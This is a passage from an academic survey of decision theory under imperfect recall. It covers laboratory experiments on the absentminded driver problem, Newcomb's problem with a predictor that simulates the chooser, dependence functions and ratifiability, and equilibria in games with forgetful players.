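If both players behave alike, then in equilibrium each exits as often as the driver would under the best plan, which is a third of the time with the original payoffs. When Huck and Müller repeatedly matched players with random new partners, their behaviour came close to this equilibrium. But players who kept the same partner learned to coordinate, with one exiting and the other staying.

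Piccione and Rubinstein had objected that a single driver cannot do this, and the results from the fixed pairs support their objection. Two people resemble one absentminded driver only if they have no shared history that would let them take different roles.

Deck and Sarangi raise another difficulty, which is that each player gambles with her partner's money as well as her own. They cite evidence that people in experiments like to leave others a chance to decide, a preference that would make players exit less often than a lone driver would.

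Gilboa assumes in his model that whoever is at one exit has no control over the other, so this experiment cannot test that assumption. It also cannot test whether people abandon their plans, because Huck and Müller never asked the players to make any.

### Overloading one driver's memory

Deck and Sarangi wanted a single person to lose track of their position on the road. They recruited 54 students at the University of Arkansas and ran the experiment in busy places, such as the student union, to add to the distraction. Every five seconds, a handheld computer showed a new road map with payoffs of between $1 and $5 at the first exit, the second exit and the end of the road. In that time, the student had to choose whether to exit or stay, and could also earn ten cents by matching a letter. Psychologists call this divided attention, and it lets people respond to something they will not remember.

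Each student played 30 rounds, in which each of 15 maps came up twice. Her first choice counted at the first exit and her second choice at the second. She had to choose again even if she had already exited, although that choice no longer affected her payoff. She received the payoff for one round drawn at random, along with her other winnings. Students took home an average of $12.85.

The students then took a memory test. Not counting the maps from the first and last rounds, they correctly classified 7.5 of 14 maps as seen or new, compared with the 7 expected from guessing. They recognised 63% of the maps they had seen, but also claimed to have seen 55% of the new ones.

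The students' choices are better evidence that they forgot than the test, which they took only after all the driving. The map with payoffs of 1, 5 and 2 is the absentminded driver's problem with $1 added to every payoff. A student who could tell the map's first showing from its second would stay the first time and exit the second. Only 14% did that, and another 14% did the opposite.

The table compares the students' exit rates with two predictions, the best plans and the time-consistent rates. The best plans come from Deck and Sarangi. The time-consistent rates follow from the same reasoning by which the original driver exits with probability 5/9, and are not in their paper. The observed rates come from adding up Deck and Sarangi's rounded percentages.

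| Payoffs (first exit, second exit, end) | Best plan | Time-consistent plan | Observed, first showing | Observed, second showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 2 | 33% | 56% | 65% | 65% |
| 2, 5, 3 | 25% | 50% | 77% | 71% |
| 3, 5, 1 | 75% | 83% | 69% | 69% |
| 2, 4, 1 | 67% | 78% | 65% | 67% |
| 1, 4, 3 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 42% |
| 2, 5, 4 | 0% | 0% | 64% | 62% |

Deck and Sarangi designed the first two maps to produce the paradox and conclude that many students fell into it. Students exited from these maps far more often than they would under the best plan. But they exited almost as often from the last map, where even a driver who thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit should stay. The exit rate was between 62% and 77% on five of the six maps, although the time-consistent rates range from 0% to 83%.

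Deck and Sarangi find the last map puzzling too, since it differs from the one above it only by $1 at each point. The students weren't choosing at random, since on the three maps where the end of the road paid most, over 40% of them reached it every time, compared with the less than 2% expected by chance. An attraction to a $5 exit might explain much of the table.

At the end, the students programmed an imaginary car with a single instruction, exit or stay, that applied at both exits. On the map with payoffs of 1, 5 and 2, 54% had taken the first exit themselves but told the car to stay, as did 57% on the map with payoffs of 2, 5 and 3. On the last map, only 30% of students had ended up where they later sent the car. Deck and Sarangi treat the programming as the planning stage, but it came after the driving, so the students were not abandoning a plan they had already made.

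Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2014), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, point out that the two stages also offered different options. The programmed car had to do the same thing at both exits, so with payoffs of $1, $5 and $2, the best program was to stay on the road, which earned $2. A student on the road could choose afresh at each exit, and exiting a third of the time earns $2.33 on average. A consistent student could therefore program the car to stay but sometimes exit when driving herself.

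Deck and Sarangi published a version of their study in 2009 as *Inducing imperfect recall in the lab*.

### Filling an urn twice

Levati and colleagues designed an experiment to make the plan and the later choices comparable. They tested 144 students in Jena, Germany, in 2009. Like Deck and Sarangi, they gave participants a large number of maps, but they dropped the time limit because they wanted to know what people do when they think about the decision.

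For each map, a participant first made a plan by filling an imaginary urn with 100 balls, each marked "exit" or "continue". The computer drew a ball at the first intersection and, if it was marked "continue", put it back and drew again from the same urn at the second. After planning for every map, the participant began the action stage, where she saw each map twice among 144 decisions and filled a new urn each time. In both stages she could set any probability of exiting, which Deck and Sarangi's students could not do when they programmed the car.

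For half of the participants, the first urn always applied at the first intersection, so only their poor memory kept them from knowing where they were. The experimenters call this induced absentmindedness. For the other half, the computer randomly assigned the two urns to the intersections. Under this imposed absentmindedness, even a participant who recognised a map could not tell which intersection she was deciding for.

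The large number of maps was necessary in the imposed condition too, because someone who recognised a map could fill one urn with "exit" and the other with "continue". With the driver's payoffs multiplied by ten, this would earn 20 points on average, compared with 13.3 for the best plan.

The experimenters also asked half of the participants in each condition to guess which intersection they were at and to bet on the guess. They estimated from the choices and bets that participants in the induced condition truly recalled an earlier showing only about 2% to 3% of the time.

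The next table gives average exit rates for two of the ten sets of payoffs that create the driver's conflict. Each group had 36 participants.

| | Payoffs 0, 40, 10: plan | Payoffs 0, 40, 10: later | Payoffs 20, 50, 30: plan | Payoffs 20, 50, 30: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induced, with guesses | 22% | 56% | 37% | 58% |
| Induced, without guesses | 23% | 47% | 36% | 50% |
| Imposed, with guesses | 26% | 31% | 39% | 44% |
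| Imposed, without guesses | 20% | 24% | 36% | 42% |
| Best plan | 33% | | 25% | |
| Time-consistent plan | | 56% | | 50% |

In all four groups and for all ten sets of payoffs, participants exited more often in the action stage than they had planned. Of these 40 differences, 35 are statistically significant at the 5% level, and the other five are in the imposed condition.

Participants always planned first, so they might have exited more often later because they were tired or careless. But where continuing was clearly best, the average exit rate rose only from about 3% to about 5%, far too little to explain the rest.

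Over all ten sets of payoffs, participants in the induced condition continued with 69% of the probability they had planned, compared with 85% in the imposed condition. A driver who starts from the best plan and keeps revising it as Piccione and Rubinstein describe ends up continuing with two thirds (67%) of the planned probability. The induced result is close to this, but the imposed condition is the better test because the odds of being at either intersection are known. People in the induced condition may have falsely felt that they had seen a map before, as Deck and Sarangi's participants did, and that would push them towards exiting.

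### Which reading the participants followed

Each urn in the action stage applied at only one intersection, which matches the limited control that Aumann, Hart and Perry say the driver has. On their view, someone may have good reason to depart from a plan only if it was not the best one. With the driver's payoffs, participants planned to exit too rarely, about 20% to 26% of the time instead of 33%. A person who expects to continue that often at the other intersection does better by exiting at this one. The increase in exits for these payoffs is therefore no evidence against Aumann, Hart and Perry's account, even as a description of behaviour.

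The payoffs of 20, 50 and 30 provide a sharper test, although Levati and colleagues do not use them this way. With these payoffs, participants planned to exit too often, 36% to 39% of the time instead of 25%. If they had treated the other intersection as fixed, they should have exited less when they came to act. They exited more in all four groups, as Piccione and Rubinstein's kind of revision would lead them to do. Averages can hide large differences between individuals, but this is better evidence for the wider reading than the results from the driver's own payoffs.

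Neither reading explains what participants did with their guesses. In the imposed condition, their guesses about which intersection they were at were no better than chance. Yet with the driver's payoffs, they exited 25% of the time when they guessed they were at the first intersection, almost exactly as planned, and 41% of the time when they guessed the second. A driver who reasons in either of the ways discussed in 1997 would weigh both possibilities each time instead of acting on a guess about one.

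Something similar happened when the payoffs were 50, 10 and 30. Exiting at the first intersection guarantees the highest payoff. Over 90% of plans were to exit for certain, but the proportion fell to 56% in the action stage. Levati and colleagues suggest that some participants were thinking of the second intersection, where continuing pays 30 and exiting pays 10. They conclude that absentminded people sometimes behave as if they knew where they were.

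*Temptation and Retirement Accounts* (Salaghe and colleagues, 2020) applies the absentminded driver problem to investors who are distracted from a prudent mix of safe and risky assets.

### Whether they should have changed their plans

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry claim that there is no inconsistency. Their claim is about what a rational driver has reason to do, so it would not be refuted even if every student in Jena had exited more than planned. If all the students had kept to their plans, that would not have shown that doing so was right either. The same students acted on worthless guesses and passed up a sure 50 points, and nobody takes this as a reason to think that such choices are rational.

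What the participants earned cannot settle the matter. With the driver's payoffs, someone who exits 22% of the time averages about 12.9 points per trip, while someone who exits 56% of the time averages about 11.8. So the change makes her worse off, but hardly anyone disputed the arithmetic in 1997. The dispute was over what the driver can control, and an experimenter has to decide what each choice controls before anyone can take part. (The loss here is also worth less than one euro cent, which gave participants little reason to work out the best answer.)

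None of the three experiments gave participants the lasting control that Piccione and Rubinstein had in mind. An experimenter could provide it by letting a participant refill the urn once, for the current draw and any later one. Even then, the results would show only whether people use this control, because the best advance plan would not change.

The data give some support to Piccione and Rubinstein's doubt that anyone would see the driver as two separate selves, because some participants exited more often when they already planned to exit too much. Levati and colleagues conclude that real decisions are prone to inconsistency when people are absentminded and cannot commit themselves. Anyone designing a procedure for forgetful people therefore has a reason to let them make binding plans, whichever side was right in the 1997 debate.

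## When the chooser may be the predictor's simulation, 2005–2024

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its forecast by simulating the chooser, she may not know whether she is the real chooser or the simulation, even though, unlike the students in Jena, she has nothing to forget. In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used this uncertainty in a blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, to argue for taking one box without supposing that a choice can affect the past.

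Aaronson argues that a chooser can let her decision depend on anything she remembers. He imagines a chooser who remembers a summer camp, a counsellor called Andrew and a hidden candy bar, counts the letters in the names, and takes one box because the total is odd. He therefore calls predicting her choice "you-complete", meaning that it is as hard as predicting anything else about her, and concludes that the predictor has to run a copy of her. She cannot prove that she is the original by pinching herself, because the copy would do the same.

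Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be the original or the simulation. If she is the original, the opaque box is already full or empty, and leaving the other box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, her choice determines whether the predictor puts in the million, so taking one box makes the original $1,000,000 richer. By CDT, taking one box is then better by

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

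Taking one box is better even if her probability of being the simulation is far below one half. If that probability is s, one box is better whenever 1,000,000s is greater than 1,000(1 − s), which holds for any s above 1/1001, or about 0.1%. The threshold in the Meta-Newcomb problem was almost the same, but there the chooser's beliefs depended on what she expected to do. A chooser whom the predictor always simulates has the same chance of being the simulation whatever she expects to do, so she can settle on one box.

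Neal, who had made a similar argument in 2006, compares this with EDT. If the original and the simulation choose alike with probability R, one-boxing is better by $999,000 × R under EDT, and by $499,500 under CDT regardless of R. When R is close to 1, the EDT figure is about twice the CDT figure, because an evidential chooser counts what both copies will do, while a causal chooser counts only her own contribution. When R = ½, the other copy's choice is independent of hers, and the two figures are equal.

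### Who might be a copy

The first commenter on Aaronson's post, Wolfgang, doubted that predicting a choice requires a complete emulation, since a small part of the brain might be enough. Aaronson replied that the chooser could base her decision on any memory, so a predictor that can foresee the decision can foresee the rest. Another commenter answered that people have limited computing power and cannot base a choice on just anything. Wolfgang later added that if the argument became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether the chooser knew and accepted it.

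Neal accepts Aaronson's conclusion only for predictors that are almost never wrong. He describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor might be right 80% of the time just from church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. This predictor simulates no one, and Neal recommends taking both boxes. But to be right 99.99% of the time, a predictor would have to foresee whether a certain memory will surface or a pencil lead will break at the wrong moment, and he thinks only a detailed simulation of the chooser and her surroundings could do this.

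Such a simulation may be impossible. Neal notes that quantum physics rules out an exact copy of a brain, and that nobody knows whether a rougher copy would reliably choose as the original does. A chooser that was a program on a digital computer would be easy to copy, but he treats that as a different problem. He also assumes that a detailed enough simulation would be conscious. If not, a conscious chooser can tell that she is the original, and he thinks she should treat the forecast like one made from library records.

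A simulation that stops soon after choosing will never spend the million, so it might not care whether the original gets it. If the chooser wouldn't care about the original's money if she were the simulation, only the case where she is the original matters to her, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Aaronson assumes that she wants to maximise what the person in the real world earns. Neal argues that it would be bizarre for a simulation to have no sympathy for someone with nearly identical thoughts, especially as it can never be sure that it is not that person. He adds that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about her present self would not care about her own future either. This last step is doubtful, since people commonly care about their own future without caring about a duplicate's. But the argument for taking one box needs very little sympathy. At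 even odds of being the simulation or the original, it works if the simulation values a dollar for the original at more than a thousandth of what the original does.

The copies might also be able to tell themselves apart. Cooper and colleagues give the example of twins wearing differently coloured shoes in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each twin can see that she is not the other, so a causal reasoner who considers only the positions that fit what she sees will defect, even though the twins are very likely to choose alike. Conitzer's black and white rooms raised the same difficulty for EDT. Cooper and colleagues respond by letting an agent give some probability to being something whose observations differ from its own. They also suggest that a chooser should perhaps identify with an accurate forecast even if the predictor did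 not simulate her, reasoning that anything certain to act as she does is, for this purpose, a copy.

### A predictor who is right 75% of the time

In Cooper and colleagues' next example, the opaque box is full with probability 0.75 if the chooser takes one box and 0.25 if she takes both. Beforehand, the expected payoff is $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing. A predictor could produce these odds by tossing a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the chooser and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. If it lands heads, the predictor fills the box half the time without simulating her.

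This has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, with one chooser after heads and two after tails. Thirders treat the three possible positions as equally likely, which gives her a 1/3 chance of being the simulation. Halfers keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and split it equally between the two choosers, which gives her a 1/4 chance. Both figures are far above 0.1%, so CDT recommends taking one box in either case.

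Neal finds it hard to imagine a simulation that the chooser cannot tell from herself but that is right only 70% of the time. He suggests that the errors might instead come from a careless assistant who fills the boxes. Suppose the predictor always simulates the chooser, but half the time the assistant ignores the result and fills the box at random. The predictor is again right 75% of the time. There are always two choosers, so thirding and halfing both give a probability of 1/2 of being the simulation, but what the simulation does matters only half the time. The formula used for the case of even odds gives the advantages in the table.

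| | Chance of being simulated: thirding | Halfing | Advantage of one box: thirding | Halfing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor tosses a coin | 1/3 | 1/4 | $332,667 | $249,250 |
| Assistant is careless | 1/2 | 1/2 | $249,500 | $249,500 |

The thirding figures differ only because the average number of choosers differs. That average is 3/2 with the coin and 2 with the assistant. If we multiply each figure by its average, both become $499,000, the advantage that one-boxing had beforehand.

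The halfing figures don't match in this way, and with other prizes the mismatch can change the choice. Suppose the transparent box holds $400,000. Beforehand, one-boxing is still better by $100,000 on average, and a causal thirder takes one box in both stories. A causal halfer takes one box if the assistant is careless but both boxes if the predictor tosses a coin, because ¼ × $1,000,000 is less than ¾ × $400,000. The odds of finding the million are the same in both stories, so she would lose money because of a detail of how the predictor works.

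A causal chooser who thirds also agrees with EDT as the predictor becomes less accurate. If the predictor simulates her with probability s and otherwise guesses, it is right with probability (1 + s)/2. With the original prizes, she takes one box whenever s is above 0.001. This means the predictor must be right more than 50.05% of the time, which is the same threshold as under EDT.

### Following a majority of simulations

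Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority. Suppose that the original and all three simulations take one box with probability p, each drawing independently. The majority takes one box with probability 3p² − 2p³, so the original earns on average

1,000,000(3p² − 2p³) + 1,000(1 − p) dollars.

The best p is about 0.99983, and it yields $1,000,000.08. Always taking one box would yield eight cents less.

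A chooser can find the same p from inside the problem. She has a 1/4 chance of being the original, in which case taking one box costs her $1,000. She has a 3/4 chance of being one of the simulations, but her choice then matters only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Taking one box is therefore better by

¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000,

which is zero at the best p. Neal takes the eight cents as a refutation of the idea that the copies are a single person who must always make the same choice.

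Under the formula, the chooser has a causal reason to take both boxes if p is 0, because no single simulation can then change the majority. A chooser who expects all her copies to take both boxes can get no more than $1,000.

Sjölander takes the planner's point of view and does not ask which copy the chooser is. If the best plan is a random one, a small increase in its probability of one-boxing, p, raises the chance of the million by 0.001 per unit of probability, which is the ratio of the two prizes. This condition holds at p = 0.99983.

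### Dependence functions

Piccione and Rubinstein showed that if every decision belongs to an exact copy of the agent, CDT with thirding always permits the best plan. Cooper and colleagues ask whether any Newcomb-like problem can be rewritten so that it contains only exact copies.

They call any part of the world whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy, such as a predictor or a twin, a dependant. A dependence function F gives the dependant's behaviour for each policy the agent might follow. In Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the agent takes one box and F(p) the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box. A perfect predictor has F(p) = p, and one that is right 75% of the time has F(p) = ¼ + ½p. The function doesn't specify why the two probabilities vary together.

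A dependant can be turned into simulations if we treat it as drawing some number N of actions independently from the agent's policy, then acting on the sample by a fixed rule. Each draw can stand for one simulated agent making one choice. Cooper and colleagues prove that a suitable rule exists exactly when F can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's actions with no negative coefficients. For the 75% predictor, F(p) equals ¾p + ¼(1 − p), so one simulation is enough. As in the careless assistant's case, the predictor fills the box with probability 3/4 if the simulation takes one box and 1/4 if it takes both.

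The coefficients cannot be negative because each is a sum of probabilities. The chance of sampling a given sequence of actions is a product of the agent's probabilities, and the rule multiplies this product by a probability of its own. Adding the results over all sequences gives the polynomial.

A predictor with F(p) = 4p(1 − p) fails the condition. It always fills the box for an agent who tosses a fair coin and never fills it for one who always makes the same choice. But in a sample of fair coin tosses, every toss sometimes lands the same way, and the rule would then have to leave the box empty. With two actions, a polynomial meets the condition if F(p) is strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p is.

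If all the dependence functions meet the condition, Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem linking ratifiability to the slope of the ex ante payoff still applies, so the best plan is always ratifiable. The ratifiable policies are also the same whichever simulation model one chooses, as with the coin and the careless assistant.

This works only if the simulations output single actions. A predictor that can read the agent's program might calculate the agent's probabilities directly, but Cooper and colleagues give an example in which an agent who imagines its whole policy passing through F wants to abandon the best plan.

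### Dorothea and Theodora

Their main example is about twins who have robbed a bank together. Dorothea decides once whether to cooperate with her sister by staying silent or to defect by testifying against her. Theodora decides twice, and a drug makes her forget the first occasion. If she defects either time, she counts as having defected.

| Dorothea's payoff | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
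|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Defecting is worth 2 to Dorothea whatever Theodora does, and Theodora's cooperation is worth 3 to Dorothea whatever she does herself. The twins reason alike, but Theodora is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she thinks that Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

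This is 1/6 if Dorothea always defects, 1/2 if she tosses a fair coin and 5/6 if she always cooperates. Dorothea can get the same function by imagining that Theodora runs three simulations of her at each waking, then with probability 5/6 does what the majority of them do and otherwise does the opposite. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so thirding gives her a probability of 6/7 of being simulated.

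If Dorothea is the real one, cooperating costs her 2. If she is one of the simulations, her choice matters only when the other two at that waking disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Cooperating then raises Theodora's chance of cooperating at that waking by 2/3. This is worth 3 to the real Dorothea, but only if Theodora cooperates at her other waking too, which has probability F(p). Altogether, cooperating instead of defecting gains

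6/7 × 3 × (4/3)p(1 − p) × F(p) − 1/7 × 2.

The ex ante payoff is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². (The paper's main text omits the square, but the appendix includes it.) Its slope is seven times the gain from cooperating just once, because there are seven Dorotheas.

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Ex ante payoff | Gain from cooperating just once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | −2/7 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | 0 |
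| about 0.88 | 2.19 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.08 | −2/7 |

The first three rows are ratifiable. Always defecting is ratifiable because one cooperating simulation cannot change a majority of defectors. Always cooperating is not, because one defecting simulation cannot change a majority of cooperators, so only the real Dorothea's choice has any effect, and she gains by defecting. The best plan is to cooperate about 88% of the time, which leaves the simulations divided often enough for each one's choice to matter.

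So Dorothea can justify the best plan from inside the problem, but she can also justify defecting, and even the 36% plan, which has the lowest ex ante payoff. Suspecting that she is a simulation does not help her choose among these plans. This difficulty does not arise in the original Newcomb problem with one simulation, because only one-boxing is ratifiable there.

### When no number of simulations is enough

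In a second version, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random with probability 0.2, so if she tries to cooperate with probability p, she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She thinks that Theodora will cooperate at both wakings with that same total probability, and therefore at each waking with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). Dorothea's ex ante payoff is 2.1 + 0.8p, so she should always try to cooperate. But no fixed number of simulations can reproduce the square root, because it is not a polynomial in p.

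One remedy is approximation: Theodora could run N simulations and replace p in the formula with the proportion that cooperate. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for every continuous dependence function, the approximation approaches the true function as N grows, and the best plans for the approximate problems approach the best plans for the real one. Each best plan for an approximate problem is ratifiable in that problem. For the twins, always cooperating is the only ratifiable plan once N is large enough.

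An approximation can also make bad policies ratifiable. It can stay close to the true function and still have many tiny wiggles, and a policy can become ratifiable at the top or bottom of a wiggle. Carefully chosen wiggles can make almost any policy the limit of ratifiable ones. The best policies, however, are limits of ratifiable ones whichever approximations are used.

Ratifiability depends only on small changes, so another remedy is to have the simulations reproduce Theodora's behaviour only near the policy that Dorothea expects to follow, rather than for every p. Cooper and colleagues show that such a local model exists exactly when the dependence function is differentiable, meaning that it has a well-defined slope. If Dorothea expects to cooperate for certain, one simulation at each waking is enough. Theodora cooperates with probability 0.95 if the simulation cooperates and 0.53 if it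 defects. Dorothea gives probability 2/3 to being one of the simulations, where cooperating gains 1.2, and 1/3 to being herself, where it loses 1.6. The expected net gain is about 0.27, so always cooperating is ratifiable.

The local model changes with the policy the chooser expects to follow. She has to believe that her policy is evidence about which simulations Theodora runs but does not cause Theodora to run them. A causal reasoner can accept this, since she treats the million in Newcomb's box the same way.

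### Generalised generalised thirding

Cooper and colleagues then drop the simulations altogether. Suppose that the agent shifts its policy a small distance towards an action a. A dependant's policy will shift too, and one can describe its shift by a target, the behaviour it moves towards, and a weight, which is how fast it moves there compared with the agent. "Generalised generalised thirding" uses the weights to set beliefs:

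belief in a decision point = (weight of its dependant × expected number of visits) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all decision points).

The agent also assumes that if it is that dependant, choosing a makes the dependant behave according to the target for a. Giving an exact copy weight 1 and the action a itself as its target yields ordinary thirding. If a simulation model exists, using its number of simulations as the weight gives the same beliefs as the model. The theorem about slopes holds here too, so the best plan is ratifiable whenever the dependence functions are differentiable.

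The weights are not unique. In the second twin problem, Cooper and colleagues give Dorothea a weight of 0.8 and Theodora a weight of 2. Since Theodora wakes twice, Dorothea's probability of being herself is 0.8/4.8 = 1/6, compared with 1/3 in the local model. Cooperating then gains 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6. A larger weight for Theodora makes it more likely that Dorothea is Theodora but reduces what she can achieve as Theodora by the same factor, so the verdict on her policy doesn't change.

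This freedom makes it hard to regard the numbers as beliefs about where she is. If the predictor runs three simulations, a probability of 3/4 reflects the actual number of choosers. But if Theodora is only a sister who reasons alike, no fact about the world makes 5/6 a better answer than 2/3. The weights serve mainly to make the causal calculation agree with the slope of the ex ante payoff.

It is also unclear what should count as a dependant. Neal describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone, based on what most people choose. A chooser who considers herself typical will treat her choice as evidence about the majority, so under EDT she should take one box. But either everyone finds the million or nobody does, so those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. Neal concludes that she should take both.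 She would take one, however, if she identified with the forecast. By the same reasoning, someone who fears that a gene causes both smoking and cancer might wonder whether she is the gene. The mathematics allows this because any part of the world that varies with her policy can be a dependant. Actual simulations give a causal reasoner a much better reason to take one box than correlation does.

### Dependence that jumps

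All these results assume that the agent and its dependants randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues use a game to show what can go wrong without this assumption. An agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes. The predictor runs a copy of the agent and puts $3 in the box that the copy does not take. If the copy takes neither, the predictor chooses a box at random. An agent that can randomise separately from its copy does best by picking a box at random, which earns 50 cents on average. If the two must always make the same choice, any box the agent buys is empty, so the best plan is to buy neither. But an agent that expects to buy neither box thinks each has an even chance of holding $3, so it wants to buy one. Giving some probability to being the copy does not solve this problem, because the copy's choice does not affect the payoff if the agent buys neither box.

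The results also require the dependence functions to be at least continuous. Nozick's stipulation that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who decides at random, which Neal considers unmotivated, violates this requirement. Under it, a chooser who is certain to take one box gets the million, but one who is only 99.999% likely to do so does not.

With a single forecast, a causal chooser could still justify one-boxing by supposing that she might be the forecast. This justification fails if the predictor makes two forecasts and leaves the box empty only if both are for two boxes. Each forecast is for one box if the chooser is certain to take one, and otherwise for two. Her best plan is to take one box for certain. Both forecasts are then for one box, and changing either of them alone would still leave the box full. So her choice makes no difference if she is one of the forecasts,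 and taking both boxes gains her $1,000 if she is the real chooser. She therefore has a reason to abandon the best plan as long as she thinks she might be real.

Cooper and colleagues prove that some problem of this kind defeats every theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. First, an agent must give some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and must think that choosing an action as that copy makes the action more likely. Second, it must give no probability to situations that cannot occur under its policy. Without the second condition, the chooser could imagine that she is the second forecast and that the first predicted two boxes, so her choice would decide whether she gets the million.

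The jump causes the trouble because a tiny change in her policy reverses both forecasts at once, while a causal reasoner considers changing only one at a time. If each forecast is instead for one box with probability p, the forecasts depend smoothly on her policy. The best plan is then to take one box 99.95% of the time, and each forecast has just enough influence to make that plan ratifiable.

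## Many decisions, several players and the cost of computing, 2018–2026

A Newcomb predictor responds to the agent's plan but has nothing to win or lose. If the agent instead faces an opponent who wants to beat her, forgetting can leave the players with no pair of plans that both would keep.

### A driver and a policeman

Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, add a policeman to the absentminded driver problem. The driver is a fugitive who cannot tell the highway's two exits apart. If she takes the second exit, a camera detects her and the policeman catches her. She can escape by taking the first exit or staying on the highway, but the policeman can wait at one of these places. If she escapes, she gets 1 and he gets −1. If he catches her, both get 0.

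Let p be her probability of continuing at an exit and q the probability that he waits at the first exit. She escapes with probability

p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. This game has no such equilibrium in behavioural strategies. A driver who randomises at each exit sometimes takes the second one, where she is sure to lose. So for any q, either always exiting or always continuing does better than every p in between. But if she does the same thing every time, the policeman waits where she will go, and she then wants to do the opposite.

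The same thing can happen without absentmindedness. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, the forgetful penalty taker plays against a goalkeeper. If she favours one side, he dives that way. If both toss a fair coin for every decision, she would do better to go left twice, because her two picks would then always match.

Lambert and colleagues restore equilibrium by applying to every player the multiself test, in which only the present action can change. Under thirding, the driver is at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + p). Continuing there is worth pq, and exiting is worth 1 − q. At the second exit, continuing is worth q, and exiting is worth nothing. Averaged over the two exits, continuing and exiting are equally good when 2pq = 1 − q. The policeman is indifferent when p² = 1 − p, because the driver is then as likely to stay on the highway as to take the first exit. Both conditions hold at p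 ≈ 0.618 and q ≈ 0.447, and the driver then escapes about 38% of the time.

Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has at least one multiself equilibrium, and that these are the ordinary equilibria when no player forgets anything. Their proof relies on thirding, and they leave open whether the result holds for other beliefs about position.

The equilibrium in their example is strange because p = 0.618 is the worst p the driver could choose against this policeman. If she always exited, she would escape 55% of the time. The equilibrium passes the multiself test because the slope of her payoff is zero there, as it was at p = 7/30 on the highway with three exits. But p = 0.618 would be her best choice if the policeman could find out p and respond to it. She would then escape with probability p² or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, and that minimum is highest at p = 0.618.

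With a mixed strategy, she would toss a coin before setting out and then either exit at every opportunity or never exit. She would escape half the time, as often as she could if she recognised the exits. Lambert and colleagues accept that mixed strategies also guarantee an equilibrium, but associate them with players who can plan all their later actions.

EDT does not help here. An evidential driver changes p at both exits together, so she compares the same whole plans as before and finds no equilibrium.

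### Empty threats and advance plans

In a longer version of the game, the driver can surrender before she reaches the highway, which gives both players 0. If she flees, the policeman can ram her car, which gives both −1, or let her drive on. This version has a Nash equilibrium in which she surrenders because he is prepared to ram her. But his threat is not credible, because ramming her would leave him worse off than the chase would.

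Game theorists usually exclude such threats by requiring a sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982. Each player's strategy must be the best way to continue from every information set, including those the players do not expect to reach, given suitable beliefs about where they are. In the policeman's game, no pair of strategies for the highway meets this requirement. The multiself version gives a sensible answer. The policeman expects to lose about 0.38 in the chase and 1 by ramming her, so he lets her drive on, and she flees.

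Halpern and Pass also redefine sequential equilibrium, but they keep the planner's point of view, with players committing to strategies before the game begins. They object that the usual definition tests a strategy against changes that a forgetful player could not carry out, such as always naming the coin's face correctly. Under their definition, a strategy must still be optimal from positions the player does not expect to reach, but only compared with other strategies that treat indistinguishable points alike.

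The lone driver then continues with probability 2/3, as he planned in the bar. Halpern and Pass also let players choose at random among behavioural strategies beforehand, so the fugitive can toss her coin and escape half the time.

They assume that a committed player still knows her strategy later. They also discuss an "interim" equilibrium for players who can change their strategies during the game, and say that defining it raises several conceptual problems. So their main definition extends the best advance plan to games with several players, but it does not explain how a player who has not committed herself could find that plan from inside the game. Lambert and colleagues' definition starts from inside the game, but it accepts plans like the fugitive's.

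### Payoffs as polynomials

With several information sets, even a player without opponents may find it hard to calculate her best plan. Her expected payoff is the sum, over all possible endings, of each ending's payoff times the probabilities of the actions that lead to it. This sum is a polynomial in her probabilities, such as 4p − 3p² for the driver, and the ex ante optimal plan is the one that maximizes it.

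The converse also holds, as *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* shows: any polynomial in such probabilities is the expected payoff of some forgetful player. Take 2x²y − 3xyz, where x, y and z are her probabilities of continuing at three kinds of intersection. A fair coin sends her down one of two roads. On one road she passes two intersections of kind x and one of kind y, and gets 4 if she continues at all of them. The other road has one intersection of each kind, and continuing at all three costs her 6. Exiting anywhere pays nothing. If she recognises the kind of intersection but nothing else, her expected payoff is

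½ × 4x²y − ½ × 6xyz = 2x²y − 3xyz.

A method that found the best plan for every forgetful player would therefore maximise every such polynomial. Maximising them is difficult because a polynomial can have many separate peaks, and a plan at the top of a low peak gives no sign that a higher one exists.

### Three standards for a plan

The derivative theorem described earlier implies that a plan passes the test of CDT with thirding exactly when it meets the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the usual first-order conditions for a maximum when the variables are constrained. The plans that pass the stricter test, EDT with halfing, are the Nash equilibria of a team that shares one payoff and has one member in charge of each information set.

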